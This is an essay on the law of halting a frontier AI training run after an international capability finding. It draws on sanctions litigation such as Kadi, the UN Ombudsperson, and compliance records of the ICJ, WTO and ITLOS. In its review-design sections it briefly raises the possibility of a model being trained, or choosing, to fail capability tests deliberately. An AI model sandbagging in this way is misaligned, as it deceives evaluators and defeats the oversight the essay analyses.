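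The two best-known state laws are mainly about disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and has similar aims. Neither gives an official the power to stop a training run because of an outside body's finding. A state that tried to create such a power might have trouble in court, since in 2000 the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that interfered with federal sanctions on Burma. Other states would also be willing to host the developer's data centre.

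The federal government's main step in 2026 was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September. President Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. The companies promised four things, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*:

- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, during training as well as deployment;
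- an internal team that checks those controls;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- a committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution" (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*). Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that the document does not create a government-appointed auditor or specify a testing method, which leaves each company considerable freedom to choose who examines it and how.

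An outside evaluator under the accord might still report during training that a model can automate AI research, which would be something like a trigger finding. The board committee would then have to ensure that the company dealt with the problem, but it could decide that closer monitoring was enough. A company that ignored the report would be breaking only a voluntary promise. The accord says that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", so Congress could use it as a starting point. Congress would have to add a trigger, a duty to halt and an official with the power to order a halt.

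### What a halt statute would need

A workable provision could be short:

"If the Board finds that a model has reached a trigger listed in this Act, the Secretary shall within 72 hours order the developer to halt the training run, unless the Secretary determines in writing that the finding has no reasonable basis."

This creates a standing power, which is limited to a list of triggers partly for constitutional reasons. Congress may give an official wide discretion if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to follow, and a trigger that describes a capability and a test for it gives much clearer guidance than "unacceptable risk".

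The Secretary's decision keeps an American official between the foreign body and the company. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a telephone subsidy fund in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, partly because the federal agency in charge had the final say over the private company that helped run it. The same reasoning should help defend a statute that relies on an international board's advice, although a court might treat foreign officials with more suspicion. But if the Secretary rejects a finding that the treaty makes binding, the United States breaches the treaty, so the exception should be as narrow as the courts will allow.

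The Clean Air Act's ozone provisions are a good model because they have worked for decades with a similar division of labour. When the parties to the Montreal Protocol tighten a phase-out timetable, the Act requires the EPA to speed up its own phase-out by regulation. American companies answer to the EPA, not directly to the Protocol's parties. Where the Act and the Protocol conflict, the stricter one applies. According to the D.C. Circuit, the United States had cut its use of methyl bromide to less than 39 per cent of the 1991 level by 2006. The model's weakness is that an EPA regulation usually takes many months of drafts and public comments, so a halt statute would have to let the Secretary issue an order first and take comments afterwards.

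Judicial review can be quick if Congress requires it. The 2024 law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned also required all challenges to go directly to the D.C. Circuit. That court upheld the law on 6 December 2024, and the Supreme Court heard the appeal on 10 January 2025 and ruled a week later, two days before the ban was due to begin. A halt statute could copy this, set a deadline of perhaps thirty days, and bar judges from suspending the order unless the developer shows that it will probably win. But Trump took office three days after the TikTok ruling and told the attorney general not to enforce the law. An AI statute with a mandatory order could go unenforced in the same way unless it let someone outside the executive branch sue to enforce it.

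TikTok also lost its free-speech argument, and an AI developer would certainly raise a similar one. Courts have sometimes treated computer code as speech, and a developer could claim that a halt prevents it from creating a model that will produce more speech. The government's best answer is that the order depends on what the model can do, regardless of the opinions it might express. If judges accepted this, they would probably ask only whether the halt served an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. A ninety-day order against one run would pass that test more easily than an indefinite ban on a whole class of models. The developer's case would be much stronger if the trigger concerned persuasive writing instead of automated research.

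Compensation claims are a limited threat to the halt. The Fifth Amendment requires payment when the government takes private property, but courts are reluctant to treat a temporary restriction as a taking. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month freeze on building near Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. A developer that kept its chips and saved weights would have a fairly weak claim after sixty days. It would have a better one if officials seized the hardware or deleted the model. In either case it would be suing for money afterwards, and winning would not restart the run. Congress might still choose to compensate developers for halts that turn out to rest on a bad finding, since a developer that expects compensation has less reason to fight the halt.

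### Which form of agreement

The United States can join an international agreement in three ways. All three bind the country internationally, but they differ in what they let the government do to a company.

| Form | Approval needed | Power over a developer | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | President and two-thirds of the senators present | Only if directly enforceable; otherwise needs a statute | Montreal Protocol |
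| Congressional-executive agreement | President and a majority in both houses | Yes, if the approving statute grants it | 1972 interim agreement with the Soviet Union on nuclear missiles |
| Executive agreement | President alone | None beyond existing powers | 2015 Paris climate agreement |

A treaty would need 67 votes in a full Senate. Unless it was directly enforceable, it would also need a statute, and most bills need 60 Senate votes to end debate. A congressional-executive agreement puts approval and domestic powers into one law, so it could pass with 60 senators and a majority of the House. Some senators would object that the Constitution requires a two-thirds vote for a promise to let foreign experts stop American research. They may be right politically, because the next Congress would likely try to overturn a halt that had barely passed.

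An executive agreement could be ready in days, and with the present Congress it may be the only realistic option. But on day 0 the President would still have only the four existing powers. The agreement would also be easy to abandon, as the United States has shown by leaving the Paris Agreement twice.

A later Congress can override a commitment in any legal form. Within the United States, a newer federal statute prevails over an older treaty, even one that courts apply directly. In 1986 the ICJ ruled that American support for the Contra rebels in Nicaragua was unlawful. Congress then approved more money for the Contras, and in 1988 the D.C. Circuit rejected a lawsuit based on the UN Charter because the funding law came later. If Congress passed an Act on day 20 that allowed the sixty-day run to continue, American judges would have to apply it, and the other parties to the AI treaty could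 only object that the United States was in breach.

Congress can also legislate before there is a treaty to approve. In December 2020 it passed a law to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, the gases covered by the Montreal Protocol's Kigali Amendment. The Senate did not consent to the amendment until September 2022. By then the EPA was already enforcing the limits, so ratification changed little for the companies involved. A halt statute could likewise start with findings from an American testing body and add the international board's findings once the United States had joined the treaty.

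## Court review of binding international decisions after Kadi

Even with a halt statute in force, a court could strike down a halt order issued to a particular developer. European courts have the most experience of reviewing measures that carry out binding international decisions. Much of that experience comes from the long dispute over Yassin Kadi's assets.

### Yassin Kadi's frozen assets

Under the Security Council's sanctions against Al-Qaida, a committee of Council members decides by consensus whom to list, and every UN member must then freeze the listed person's assets. The committee listed Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, in October 2001, and the EU froze his assets within days. In May 2002 the EU replaced that measure with Regulation 881/2002, which applied directly in every EU member state.

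Kadi sued in the EU's lower court, the Court of First Instance, and lost. In *Kadi v Council and Commission* (2005), the court held that the member states' duties under the UN Charter prevailed over EU law, so it could not review the regulation without indirectly reviewing the UN Security Council's resolution. It checked only for breaches of *jus cogens*, the few rules that no state may ever set aside, such as the ban on torture, and found none.

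The European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, overturned that ruling on 3 September 2008 in *Kadi*. It held that it was reviewing the EU's own regulation, not the resolution. It annulled the regulation as far as it concerned Kadi because the EU had breached his rights to defend himself and to effective judicial protection. His solicitors, Carter-Ruck, explained in *Sheikh Yassin Abdullah Kadi Press Release 18 July 2013* (2013) that nobody had given him the reasons for his listing or any of the evidence.

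The Court nevertheless kept the freeze in force for up to three months, because Kadi could otherwise have moved his money at once and the listing might still have turned out to be justified. The annulment would become final unless the EU gave its reasons for the listing within that time, according to Agence Europe's *Council must explain grounds for inclusions on list of persons* (2008).

The UN committee then let the European Commission send Kadi a summary of its reasons for listing him. One was that he had founded and directed the Muwafaq Foundation, a charity with alleged links to Al-Qaida, as Diritti Comparati's *Kadi II, or the happy ending of K’s trial* explains. Kadi replied, and the Commission relisted him on 28 November 2008, 86 days after the judgment. He sued again and won in the lower court in September 2010, but the freeze continued because an annulled EU regulation generally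 stays in force until any appeal has failed.

In July 2013 the European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2013) dismissed the appeals. The Court required at least one reason that was specific, supported by evidence and sufficient by itself to justify the listing. It found the claim about Kadi's Albanian companies too vague to answer, because the claim did not include the names of the companies or of the extremists they had supposedly funded. Most of the other reasons were specific enough, but the Commission could not support them because, according to European Sanctions' *The ECJ’s judgment in Kadi II* (2013), it had no evidence beyond the UN's summary. Advocate General Yves Bot, who advised the Court on the case, had recommended a narrower review of UN listings, but the judges did not follow him.

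The UN had already removed Kadi from its own list in October 2012. In almost twelve years of litigation, the EU never released his money while he was on that list.

### The Court's argument and its critics

The Court's reasoning in 2008 comes down to four premises:

1. EU courts must review every EU act for compliance with fundamental rights, and no international agreement can remove that duty.
2. A regulation that carries out a Council resolution is still an EU act.
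3. The UN Charter lets members choose how to carry out resolutions, so annulling the regulation does not affect the resolution's force in international law.
4. The UN's procedure for removing names did not give listed people adequate judicial protection.

If these are right, EU courts must review the regulation in full and annul it if it breaches fundamental rights.

Critics object that the ruling prevents Security Council decisions from applying uniformly. Sanctions work badly if a listed person can keep money safely in one region, and other courts could use the same argument to protect their own constitutional values. Gráinne de Búrca raised the second worry in *The European Court of Justice and the International Legal Order After Kadi* (2010) and criticised the Court for treating the EU's legal order as largely separate from international law.

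Critics also object that the Court ignored Article 103 of the UN Charter, under which Charter duties prevail over the EU treaties. The usual reply is that Article 103 ranks the duties that states owe each other but does not decide which EU regulations are valid. If an annulment stops member states from freezing someone's money, they are in breach of the UN Charter and must find another way to comply. American courts separate domestic law from international duty in much the same way.

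That reply works legally but doesn't solve the practical problem. If the 2008 annulment had taken effect at once, every member state would still have had a Charter duty to freeze Kadi's assets but no EU regulation for doing so. The third premise is also weaker than it looks, because a resolution that requires states to freeze the assets of named people leaves them very little choice of method, and because in 2013 the Court expected the Commission to produce evidence that only other governments might have held.

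Defenders of the ruling say that fair procedure helps uniform enforcement in the long run, because governments and judges are more willing to enforce a list they trust. They can point out that the UN improved its procedure under pressure from the courts. A treaty can change only the fourth premise. In his opinion of January 2008, Advocate General Miguel Poiares Maduro suggested that EU courts might not have needed to step in if the UN had offered genuine review by an independent tribunal.

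### Four other cases

Courts in Britain, Canada and Strasbourg have also reviewed measures that carried out Council decisions. None of them annulled a resolution.

| Case | What the court reviewed | What followed for the state's Charter duty |
|---|---|---|
| *Abdelrazik* (Canada, 2009) | Refusal of a passport to a listed citizen | No conflict, on the judge's reading of the travel ban |
| *Ahmed* (UK, 2010) | Ministers' power to make two asset-freezing orders | Duty unchanged; Parliament had to supply a new legal basis |
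| *Nada* (European Court of Human Rights, 2012) | Switzerland's application of a travel ban | No conflict, because Switzerland had some latitude |
| *Al-Dulimi* (European Court of Human Rights, 2016) | Swiss judges' refusal to examine a listing | No conflict, on the court's reading of the resolution |

In April 2009, Canada refused an emergency passport to Abousfian Abdelrazik, a Canadian citizen living in its embassy in Sudan. The government argued that the UN travel ban prevented him from travelling. Justice Russel Zinn of the Federal Court held that the ban did not stop citizens from going home, and that the refusal breached Abdelrazik's constitutional right to enter Canada. He gave the government 30 days to bring Abdelrazik back, and it did so within 23 days.

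In *Ahmed*, the UK Supreme Court unanimously quashed an order that let the Treasury freeze assets on reasonable suspicion of involvement in terrorism. It also quashed, by six votes to one, an article of a second order that applied the UN's Al-Qaida list, according to UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2010). The Court held that the general words of the United Nations Act 1946 did not authorise such serious interference with basic rights. Resolution 1373 had not required freezes on suspicion alone, and people on the UN list had no effective way to challenge their listing in court.

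Unlike the European Court of Justice, the UK Supreme Court refused to keep the measures in force. The Treasury asked it to delay quashing them for eight weeks in one case and six in the other (UK Supreme Court 2010). Lord Phillips replied that the court should not help to "obfuscate the effect of its judgment", and only Lord Hope would have allowed the delay. On 10 February 2010, six days after the refusal, Parliament passed a temporary Act that retrospectively treated the first order as valid. The EU regulation still covered people on the Al-Qaida list. Retrospective legislation works reasonably well when the money is still in the bank, but it could not reverse AI training done in a six-day gap.

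Youssef Nada lived in Campione, an Italian enclave of about 1.6 square kilometres surrounded by Switzerland. The UN travel ban, as the Swiss authorities applied it, in effect confined him there for several years, although Swiss investigators had closed their case against him in 2005. The European Court of Human Rights held that Switzerland had breached his right to private and family life. It thought Switzerland could have done more for him while still complying with the UN resolution, so it did not have to decide whether the UN Charter prevailed over the European Convention on Human Rights.

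Khalaf Al-Dulimi was on a different UN list, of people linked to Saddam Hussein's government. The resolution behind that list told states to freeze listed people's assets "without delay" and transfer them to a fund for Iraq. The European Court of Human Rights nevertheless read it as allowing judges to check that a listing was not arbitrary, because the text did not expressly exclude this. Judge Angelika Nussberger dissented because she thought the resolution plainly did not allow such a check.

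An AI treaty could state that no court may examine a trigger finding, but this would probably backfire in Europe. Judges could no longer avoid a conflict by interpreting the treaty generously, and the European Court of Justice has already held that an international agreement cannot override the EU's constitutional principles.

### The UN Ombudsperson

The Security Council responded to the criticism in December 2009 by creating an Ombudsperson for the Al-Qaida list, who gathers information, hears the listed person and reports to the sanctions committee. At first the Ombudsperson could not recommend removing a name, and removal still needed the committee's consensus. In June 2011 the Council gave the Ombudsperson that power and changed the voting rule, so that a name recommended for removal comes off after 60 days unless the committee unanimously decides to keep it or a member takes the matter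 to the full Council.

The office had accepted 112 petitions by 28 March 2025 (Malanjum, *Letter dated 28 March 2025 from the Ombudsperson*, United Nations, 2025). The committee had decided 105 cases through the full process. It had granted 72, removing 67 people and 28 organisations, and refused 33. Another removal followed in June 2025.

That success rate of about 69 per cent does not show that most of the original listings were wrong. Malanjum (2024) explained in *Letter dated 27 September 2024 from the Ombudsperson* that the Ombudsperson asks whether the information justifies a listing now and does not review the committee's original decision. Some people may have cut their ties with Al-Qaida since they were listed, and people with a strong case may be more likely to apply.

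Kimberly Prost, the first Ombudsperson, said at a press conference soon after the 2011 changes that she could not predict whether courts would find her powers sufficient, according to the United Nations. In 2013 the European Court of Justice held that, despite the improvements, the UN procedure did not guarantee effective judicial protection. The Ombudsperson is not a court, cannot compel states to hand over evidence and cannot annul a listing. The office also covers only one list, so it could not have helped Al-Dulimi.

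Malanjum also reported that seven states did not reply to his requests for information in two cases that ended in 2024. He warned that the office lacked full institutional autonomy, and the UN's cash shortage later prevented him from interviewing one petitioner on time. He resigned with effect from October 2025. One improvement came in 2024, when the Council decided that petitioners should receive the whole report, with security redactions, instead of a summary.

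### A halt order on a named developer

European judges must take *Kadi* into account, though American judges need not. Suppose the developer in the sixty-day case trains its model in a data centre in Ireland, and the EU has joined the treaty. The Board makes its finding, and the EU implements it through a regulation naming the developer. The European Court of Justice would almost certainly claim the power to review that regulation.

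A company targeted by an individual order has a strong claim to know the reasons, answer them and see the evidence. A developer has less to contest individually when a rule halts a class of runs, such as every run above a computing limit. It could dispute whether its run belongs to the class or whether the rule is proportionate, but it would usually have no right to a personal hearing before the rule took effect.

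The class rule is therefore easier to defend on procedure but may be harder on substance. It could stop runs that nobody has tested, and every affected company would have a reason to sue. If only one run in the world fits the description, judges would probably treat the rule as an order against that company. A capability finding better suits an order against a named developer, because the finding concerns one model. A class rule makes more sense when it uses a limit that developers can check for themselves.

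Secret evidence should cause less trouble than it did for Kadi, since the developer has the model and can rerun many of the tests. The Board might still want to hide some test questions, because a developer could train a model to fail them deliberately. It might also hold intelligence reports or other developers' trade secrets. Under the 2013 judgment, EU judges may see confidential material and decide whether the secrecy is justified. If it is, they look for a compromise, such as giving the developer a summary, and consider how far the developer's inability to respond weakens the evidence. The EU must have the full test results when it issues the order, because with only the Board's press statement it would be in the same position as the Commission in 2013.

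How closely judges examine those results could decide the case. Suppose the trigger is completing at least half of 100 agreed research tasks, and the Board counts 52 successes, but the developer shows that three of those were failures. Under an arbitrariness test like the one in *Al-Dulimi*, judges might accept the finding, because the Board's method was sensible and its mistake was small. Under the fuller review applied in 2013, they would reject it, because the model completed only 49 tasks.

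Judges could reasonably take a position between the two. In other complex technical cases, such as mergers, EU judges check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete enough to support the conclusion, but leave the expert assessment to the authority. When reviewing a halt, they could correct the count without deciding whether the Board had chosen the right 100 tasks.

Interim relief is the greatest danger to the halt, because suspending the halt until day 60 would let the developer finish the model. Suing does not by itself suspend an EU measure, but the president of the lower court can suspend it if the developer has an arguable case, urgently needs protection from serious and irreparable harm, and has interests that outweigh those on the other side.

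The EU would have a good chance of preventing that. Judges don't usually treat lost money as irreparable, because the company can claim damages. The developer would argue, fairly, that no payment could restore its lead over competitors. But the halt also protects against harm that a court could not repair later, and the developer can keep its saved weights while paused.

A judge who finds that the Board broke procedure has to choose between quashing its decision after a delay and quashing it immediately. Leaving the decision in force for three months, as the EU court did in *Kadi* (2008), would keep the chips idle while the Board gave proper reasons. Quashing it immediately, as in *Ahmed* (2010), would let training resume while legislators hurried to repair the law. The EU approach suits a halt better, although a developer can then win its case and get no immediate benefit.

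### Designing a review that courts can accept

A treaty could try to satisfy courts before anyone sues. The Board should send the developer a summary of reasons with the order, naming the trigger, the tests and the results. But a specific summary would reveal how the Board tests models and give the developer more to dispute. The Board would also have to replace some test questions after each finding. A vague summary would protect the questions but invite the same criticism that the Court made of the claim about Kadi's Albanian companies.

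The treaty also needs an independent reviewer who has access to the evidence and more power than the UN Ombudsperson. The reviewer should be able to end a halt without the states' permission, since judges are unlikely to defer to someone who can only recommend. Governments would have to accept that an official they don't control could lift the halt on a model they consider dangerous. They would also have to find reviewers who understand AI testing but have no financial ties to the leading developers, which may be difficult. The reviewers would need security clearances and a guaranteed budget before the first finding.

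Short deadlines matter because the Ombudsperson's process is far too slow for AI. Yassine Chekkouri's petition reached the committee on 23 June 2023, and the committee decided to remove him 427 days later, on 23 August 2024. That is about seven times the length of the remaining training run. A reviewer of an AI finding might have fifteen days, which should be enough to recheck the scoring and repeat the most important tests, but probably not to investigate whether the model deliberately underperformed or whether the tests measured the right capability. The reviewer will make more mistakes at that speed, so the developer should still be able to go to court afterwards.

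The last element is a rule that **the halt stays in force during review**. The treaty can bind its own reviewer to this rule, but it can't fully bind EU judges, because their power to suspend measures comes from the EU's founding treaties. In EU courts, the treaty can probably achieve no more than a strong presumption against suspension. If the finding is wrong, the developer would lose about two weeks of training and perhaps some of its lead with a fifteen-day review. Without a deadline, it could wait years, as Kadi did. He first won in court after almost seven years, and the freeze ended four years after that.

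## How states have complied with binding rulings

Even if a halt survives court review, a government must still carry it out. States comply with most final judgments of international courts, though often after years of delay. They comply much less often with interim orders to stop something immediately, which are the closest thing to a halt that international courts have issued.

### Final judgments of the International Court of Justice

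The ICJ documents each case in detail up to the judgment, but it is hard to find out what the losing state did next, so researchers have made their own counts of compliance. Their results differ partly because they define compliance differently. Paulson (2004), in *Compliance With Final Judgments of the International Court of Justice Since 1987*, asked whether a state had accepted the judgment as final and reasonably performed its obligations in good faith. Llamzon (2007), in *Jurisdiction and Compliance in Recent Decisions of the International Court of Justice*, started from the same test but ignored defiant speeches if the government later did what the Court required. Tom Ginsburg and Richard McAdams used a stricter test in *Adjudicating in Anarchy* (2004), counting any delay of more than a year as non-compliance.

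Constanze Schulte's 2004 book on compliance with the Court's decisions goes back to 1946. Webb's *Patience and Perseverance* covers roughly the decade to 2023. The figures for Ginsburg and McAdams come from Posner and Yoo's tally in *Judicial Independence in International Tribunals* (2005). That tally gives a compliance rate of 61.9 per cent, the mean of the rates for three kinds of case. Pooling the cases gives 64 per cent.

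| Study | Judgments covered | What counts as compliance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schulte | 27 cases, 1946–2003 | Proper execution, whatever the motive | Generally satisfactory; no open defiance after 1986 |
| Paulson | Final judgments, 1987–2003 | Acceptance and good-faith performance | No direct defiance; weaker compliance in five cases |
| Ginsburg and McAdams | 39 classified cases, 1947–2003 | Implementation within a year | 25 cases, or 64 per cent |
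| Llamzon | Disputed final judgments after 1986 | Later conduct in line with the judgment | Substantial compliance in almost all |
| Webb | 20 final judgments in about a decade | Acceptance and good-faith performance | Full in five, partial in four, none in four; no duty in five |

The one-year rule matters a great deal in some cases. In October 2002 the ICJ awarded the Bakassi Peninsula to Cameroon and told Nigeria to withdraw its forces. Nigeria left in August 2006, after mediation by the UN Secretary-General. Ginsburg and McAdams had recorded the case as non-compliance, while Llamzon counted it as full compliance. Llamzon's approach seems fairer for a border the two countries had contested for decades. But even the one-year rule is far too lenient for an AI halt. A government that obeyed on day 364 would count as complying, even if the developer had finished the model ten months earlier.

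Webb's categories add up to 18 judgments, not 20, and 13 of those required something of the losing state. States fully complied with five of the 13 and at least partly with nine. Some of her negative results may be premature. She counted a March 2023 ruling against the United States as unfulfilled because nobody had reported compensation talks with Iran by October of that year. She also counted the whaling judgment against Japan as unfulfilled, although Japan ended the programme the Court had condemned.

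In *Why Comply?*, Jones (2014) found no case after the International Court of Justice's 1986 Nicaragua judgment in which a state deliberately and continuously refused to comply. That finding is now out of date, because Kenya rejected the Court's 2021 judgment on its sea border with Somalia and still maintains its original claim.

States can also comply with a ruling by first settling the dispute behind it. The ICJ ruled in 2011 that Greece had wrongly objected to its northern neighbour joining NATO under the provisional name "the former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia". Webb treats Greece as having complied in 2019, when it ratified the country's membership. By then the country had agreed to call itself North Macedonia, which gave Greece most of what it wanted.

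A reluctant government can read a loosely worded ruling narrowly. In 2022 the Court told Colombia to "immediately cease" interfering with Nicaraguan vessels in Nicaraguan waters. Colombia's representative replied that the judges had never told its navy to leave.

National courts can undo compliance too. Italy's parliament passed a law to carry out a 2012 judgment that protected Germany from lawsuits over Nazi war crimes, but in 2014 the Italian Constitutional Court refused to give the judgment effect. Germany sued again in 2022. Italy set up a compensation fund the next day, and within a week Germany withdrew its request for interim measures.

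When Llamzon wrote, the Security Council had never used its power to enforce ICJ judgments. He also points out that the Charter's enforcement clause refers only to "judgments", so it may not cover interim orders.

### Interim orders to stop

A final ICJ judgment usually takes years, so a government that wanted to stop a sixty-day training run would ask for provisional measures. For most of the Court's history, lawyers disagreed about whether these measures were binding. The English text of the Court's Statute lets the Court "indicate" measures that "ought to be taken", which sounds more like advice than an order.

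The ICJ settled in *LaGrand* (2001) that its provisional measures are binding. Germany had applied to the Court on 2 March 1999, the day before Arizona was due to execute Walter LaGrand, a German citizen. The Court told the United States to take all measures at its disposal to prevent the execution while the case continued, but Arizona executed him anyway. The Court held the measures binding largely because they exist to protect the parties' rights until judgment and could not do so if states were free to ignore them.

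Schulte found that states had a mostly good record of complying with judgments but a poor record of complying with provisional measures. Llamzon partly excuses the states, because before 2001 they could reasonably argue that provisional measures were not binding. That explains some of the difference, but the measures that states ignored were also often the ones that would have hurt their interests most.

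The closest precedent for a halt to a technology programme dates from June 1973, when the ICJ ordered France to avoid nuclear tests that deposited fallout on the territory of Australia and New Zealand, which had complained about French testing in the Pacific. France denied that the Court had jurisdiction, stayed away from the hearings, and tested in the atmosphere that summer and the next. It then announced that it would test underground, and in December 1974 the Court closed the cases because the two countries had got what they wanted. An AI developer could similarly finish the training run it needed and then promise not to start another.

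States have obeyed some orders since *LaGrand*. The United States executed none of the Mexicans covered by the Court's interim order in *Avena* while the case was pending, although it later breached the 2008 order in Medellín's case. In May 2017 the Court ordered Pakistan not to execute Kulbhushan Jadhav, an Indian whom a military court had convicted of spying, until it had decided the case. Pakistan complied, but it gave up little by waiting because it kept him in prison.

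States have complied much less with orders to stop fighting. On 16 March 2022, 18 days after Ukraine filed its case, the ICJ ordered Russia to "immediately suspend" its invasion. A Kremlin spokesman rejected the order, saying Russia had not consented, and Russia was still fighting more than three years later. Webb records a Ukrainian official's hope that Russia will one day have to obey the Court's rulings as a condition of returning to normal relations. Russia might then pay for past damage, but it can't usefully obey an order to suspend an invasion years late.

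The ICJ issued three orders to Israel in 2024 in South Africa's case over Gaza. In January it told Israel to prevent genocidal acts and let in humanitarian aid. In March it ordered further measures on aid because conditions had worsened. Israel maintained that it was complying, but South Africa and UN agencies disputed this.

The order of 24 May came closer to ordering a halt. It required Israel to stop its offensive in Rafah, and any other action there, "which may inflict" living conditions that could destroy the Palestinian population. Israel read that condition as a limit on the whole order, said that its operation created no such conditions, and continued. The judges disagreed about what the order required. Dire Tladi thought the Court had ordered an end to the offensive, while several others thought Israel could continue in ways that avoided the harm described. Mediators, rather than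 the Court, eventually negotiated the ceasefires of 2025. An AI halt order should not make the duty to stop depend on a description of the danger, because the developer will say that its run isn't dangerous.

In December 2020 the ICJ set up a procedure for committees of three judges to monitor compliance with provisional measures. It had already ordered Myanmar to report regularly on its treatment of the Rohingya, but it did not require reports from Russia in 2022. According to Webb, neither the reports nor the committees' reactions are public. This secrecy would work poorly for a halt, since other governments would want to know whether a state's chips had stopped before deciding whether to keep their own idle.

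### Trade rulings

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has a better record of getting powerful states to comply, partly because the state that wins a dispute can retaliate. If the losing state doesn't comply in time, the WTO can authorise the winner to raise tariffs on the loser's exports.

Posner and Yoo used data from Marc Busch and Eric Reinhardt, who judged compliance case by case. From 1995 to 2000, WTO rulings clearly favoured the complaining government in 41 cases. The losing side complied fully in 73 per cent of them and at least partly in 88 per cent. In a smaller count of disputes between the United States and the European Union, the losing side complied in only two of six cases.

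In November 2003 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against American tariffs on steel. The European Union was ready to retaliate against about $2.2 billion of American exports, and President Bush ended the tariffs on 4 December. Research by Chad Bown, which Posner and Yoo discuss, found that dispute rulings do more to open markets when the complaining state can do serious economic damage in return.

However, the steel tariffs protected American producers for 21 months. WTO remedies normally apply only to future trade, so a government can benefit from a breach for as long as the litigation lasts. After a ruling, the losing government also gets a "reasonable period" to comply, which can be as long as 15 months under the arbitrators' guideline.

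A rich state can also pay to avoid both complying and facing retaliation. Brazil won a case against American cotton subsidies and gained the right to retaliate. In 2010 the United States agreed to pay $147.3 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton farmers, and in 2014 it settled the dispute with a further $300 million. The parties to an AI treaty should probably refuse such a deal, because the payment would not make a dangerous model safer.

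WTO rulings have become much easier to escape since December 2019. The Appellate Body needs three members to hear an appeal, and the United States had blocked new appointments until only one was left. A panel ruling does not become binding while an appeal is pending, so a government that loses can block the ruling by filing an appeal that the Appellate Body cannot hear. By the end of 2024, about thirty appeals were waiting. The EU, China and other members agreed in 2020 to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, but the United States did not join.

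In December 2022, WTO panels rejected the American claim that national security justified a later set of steel and aluminium tariffs. The United States said it would not remove them and appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had no members, so the rulings could not become binding. An AI treaty could prevent this by providing that a halt continues if the review body has no members, although the government under the halt would then have no one to hear its objection.

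### Four cases at sea

Tribunals under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea appear to have the best record. Webb counted 15 final judgments and found that states had complied with all but one, generally quite quickly. The figure slightly overstates compliance, because in at least two of the 15 the tribunal dismissed the claim, so the defendant had nothing to comply with. The judgments also mostly concern narrow questions, such as a boundary or a detained ship. Webb's count leaves out interim orders, three of which concerned ships that one state had seized from another.

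In October 2012 a Ghanaian judge detained the *ARA Libertad*, an Argentine navy training ship, at the request of a hedge fund that held unpaid Argentine bonds. On 15 December the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea ordered Ghana to release the ship immediately and unconditionally, and the ship sailed four days later. Ghana's government had no quarrel of its own with Argentina, so it probably welcomed an order that let it release the ship.

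In September 2013 Russia seized the *Arctic Sunrise*, a Dutch-flagged Greenpeace ship, and detained the 30 people on board after a protest at an oil platform. In November the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea ordered Russia to release the ship and let everyone leave once the Netherlands posted a €3.6 million bond. Russia refused to take part in the case. Foreign crew members left at the end of December under a Russian amnesty law, and Russia released the ship the following June. Another tribunal later awarded the Netherlands €5.4 million, and Russia settled in 2019 for half that sum.

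Russia also captured three Ukrainian naval vessels and 24 servicemen near the Kerch Strait in November 2018. ITLOS ordered it to release them on 25 May 2019, by 19 votes to one. Russia argued that the tribunal had no jurisdiction over military activities. Russia returned the men on 7 September in a prisoner exchange, and the ships on 18 November, shortly before peace talks in Paris. It had been much more cooperative in 2007 over a Japanese fishing boat, the *Hoshinmaru*, which mattered far less to its security and which it released after ITLOS set a bond.

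The exception in Webb's count is the South China Sea case. In its final award, in July 2016, the tribunal found that China had violated the Philippines' rights in its exclusive economic zone, the waters where a coastal state controls fishing and other resources. China called the award "null and void". Filipino crews regained some access to fishing grounds at Scarborough Shoal later that year, after President Rodrigo Duterte visited Beijing and played down the award. But that access depended on China's goodwill, and in 2023 the Philippine coastguard found a 300-metre floating barrier at the shoal.

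### The argument over independent tribunals

Posner and Yoo argue that states comply less with independent tribunals, whose judges serve fixed terms and are appointed before a dispute begins, than with arbitrators whom the two sides choose for one dispute. Independent judges can give a ruling that a state finds intolerable, while arbitrators have more reason to find an outcome that both sides can accept.

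ICJ cases seem to support this argument. States complied with 12 of 14 judgments when both sides had submitted the dispute by special agreement, 9 of 15 when jurisdiction came from a treaty, and 4 of 10 when it came from a general acceptance of the Court's authority. But the numbers are so small that counting Nigeria's eventual withdrawal as compliance would raise the last group's rate from 40 to 50 per cent. Llamzon also notes that three of the five cases with the weakest compliance in his study came to the Court by special agreement.

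Posner and Yoo found that states had complied with 206 of 220 older arbitration awards for which a historian had recorded the outcome. But there were 467 arbitrations in all, and if all the missing cases were failures, the rate would fall from 94 to 44 per cent. They also cite the tribunal that settled claims between Iran and the United States after the hostage crisis. It paid successful American claimants from an account of previously frozen Iranian money, which seems to explain its success better than how it chose its judges. An AI treaty could similarly require developers to deposit a large sum before a run begins and forfeit it if they ignore an order to halt.

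Helfer and Slaughter (2005) rejected Posner and Yoo's evidence and theory in their reply, *Why States Create International Tribunals*. They argued that states create independent tribunals to make their own promises more credible, and limit those tribunals through treaty rules, political pressure and criticism from other lawyers, among other means. European courts support this argument because they are fairly independent and have high success rates. Posner and Yoo attribute that success to Europe's unusual political and economic unity.

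Trade provides the cleanest comparison. Before the WTO, a losing government could block a ruling, and governments complied fully in 54 per cent of 68 cases from 1980 to 1994. Under the WTO the rate was 73 per cent, but the difference was not statistically significant. Posner and Yoo acknowledge that all these rates also depend on which disputes governments choose to litigate. Their evidence supports their cautious claim that nobody has shown independent tribunals to be more effective, but it is too weak to show that independence reduces compliance.

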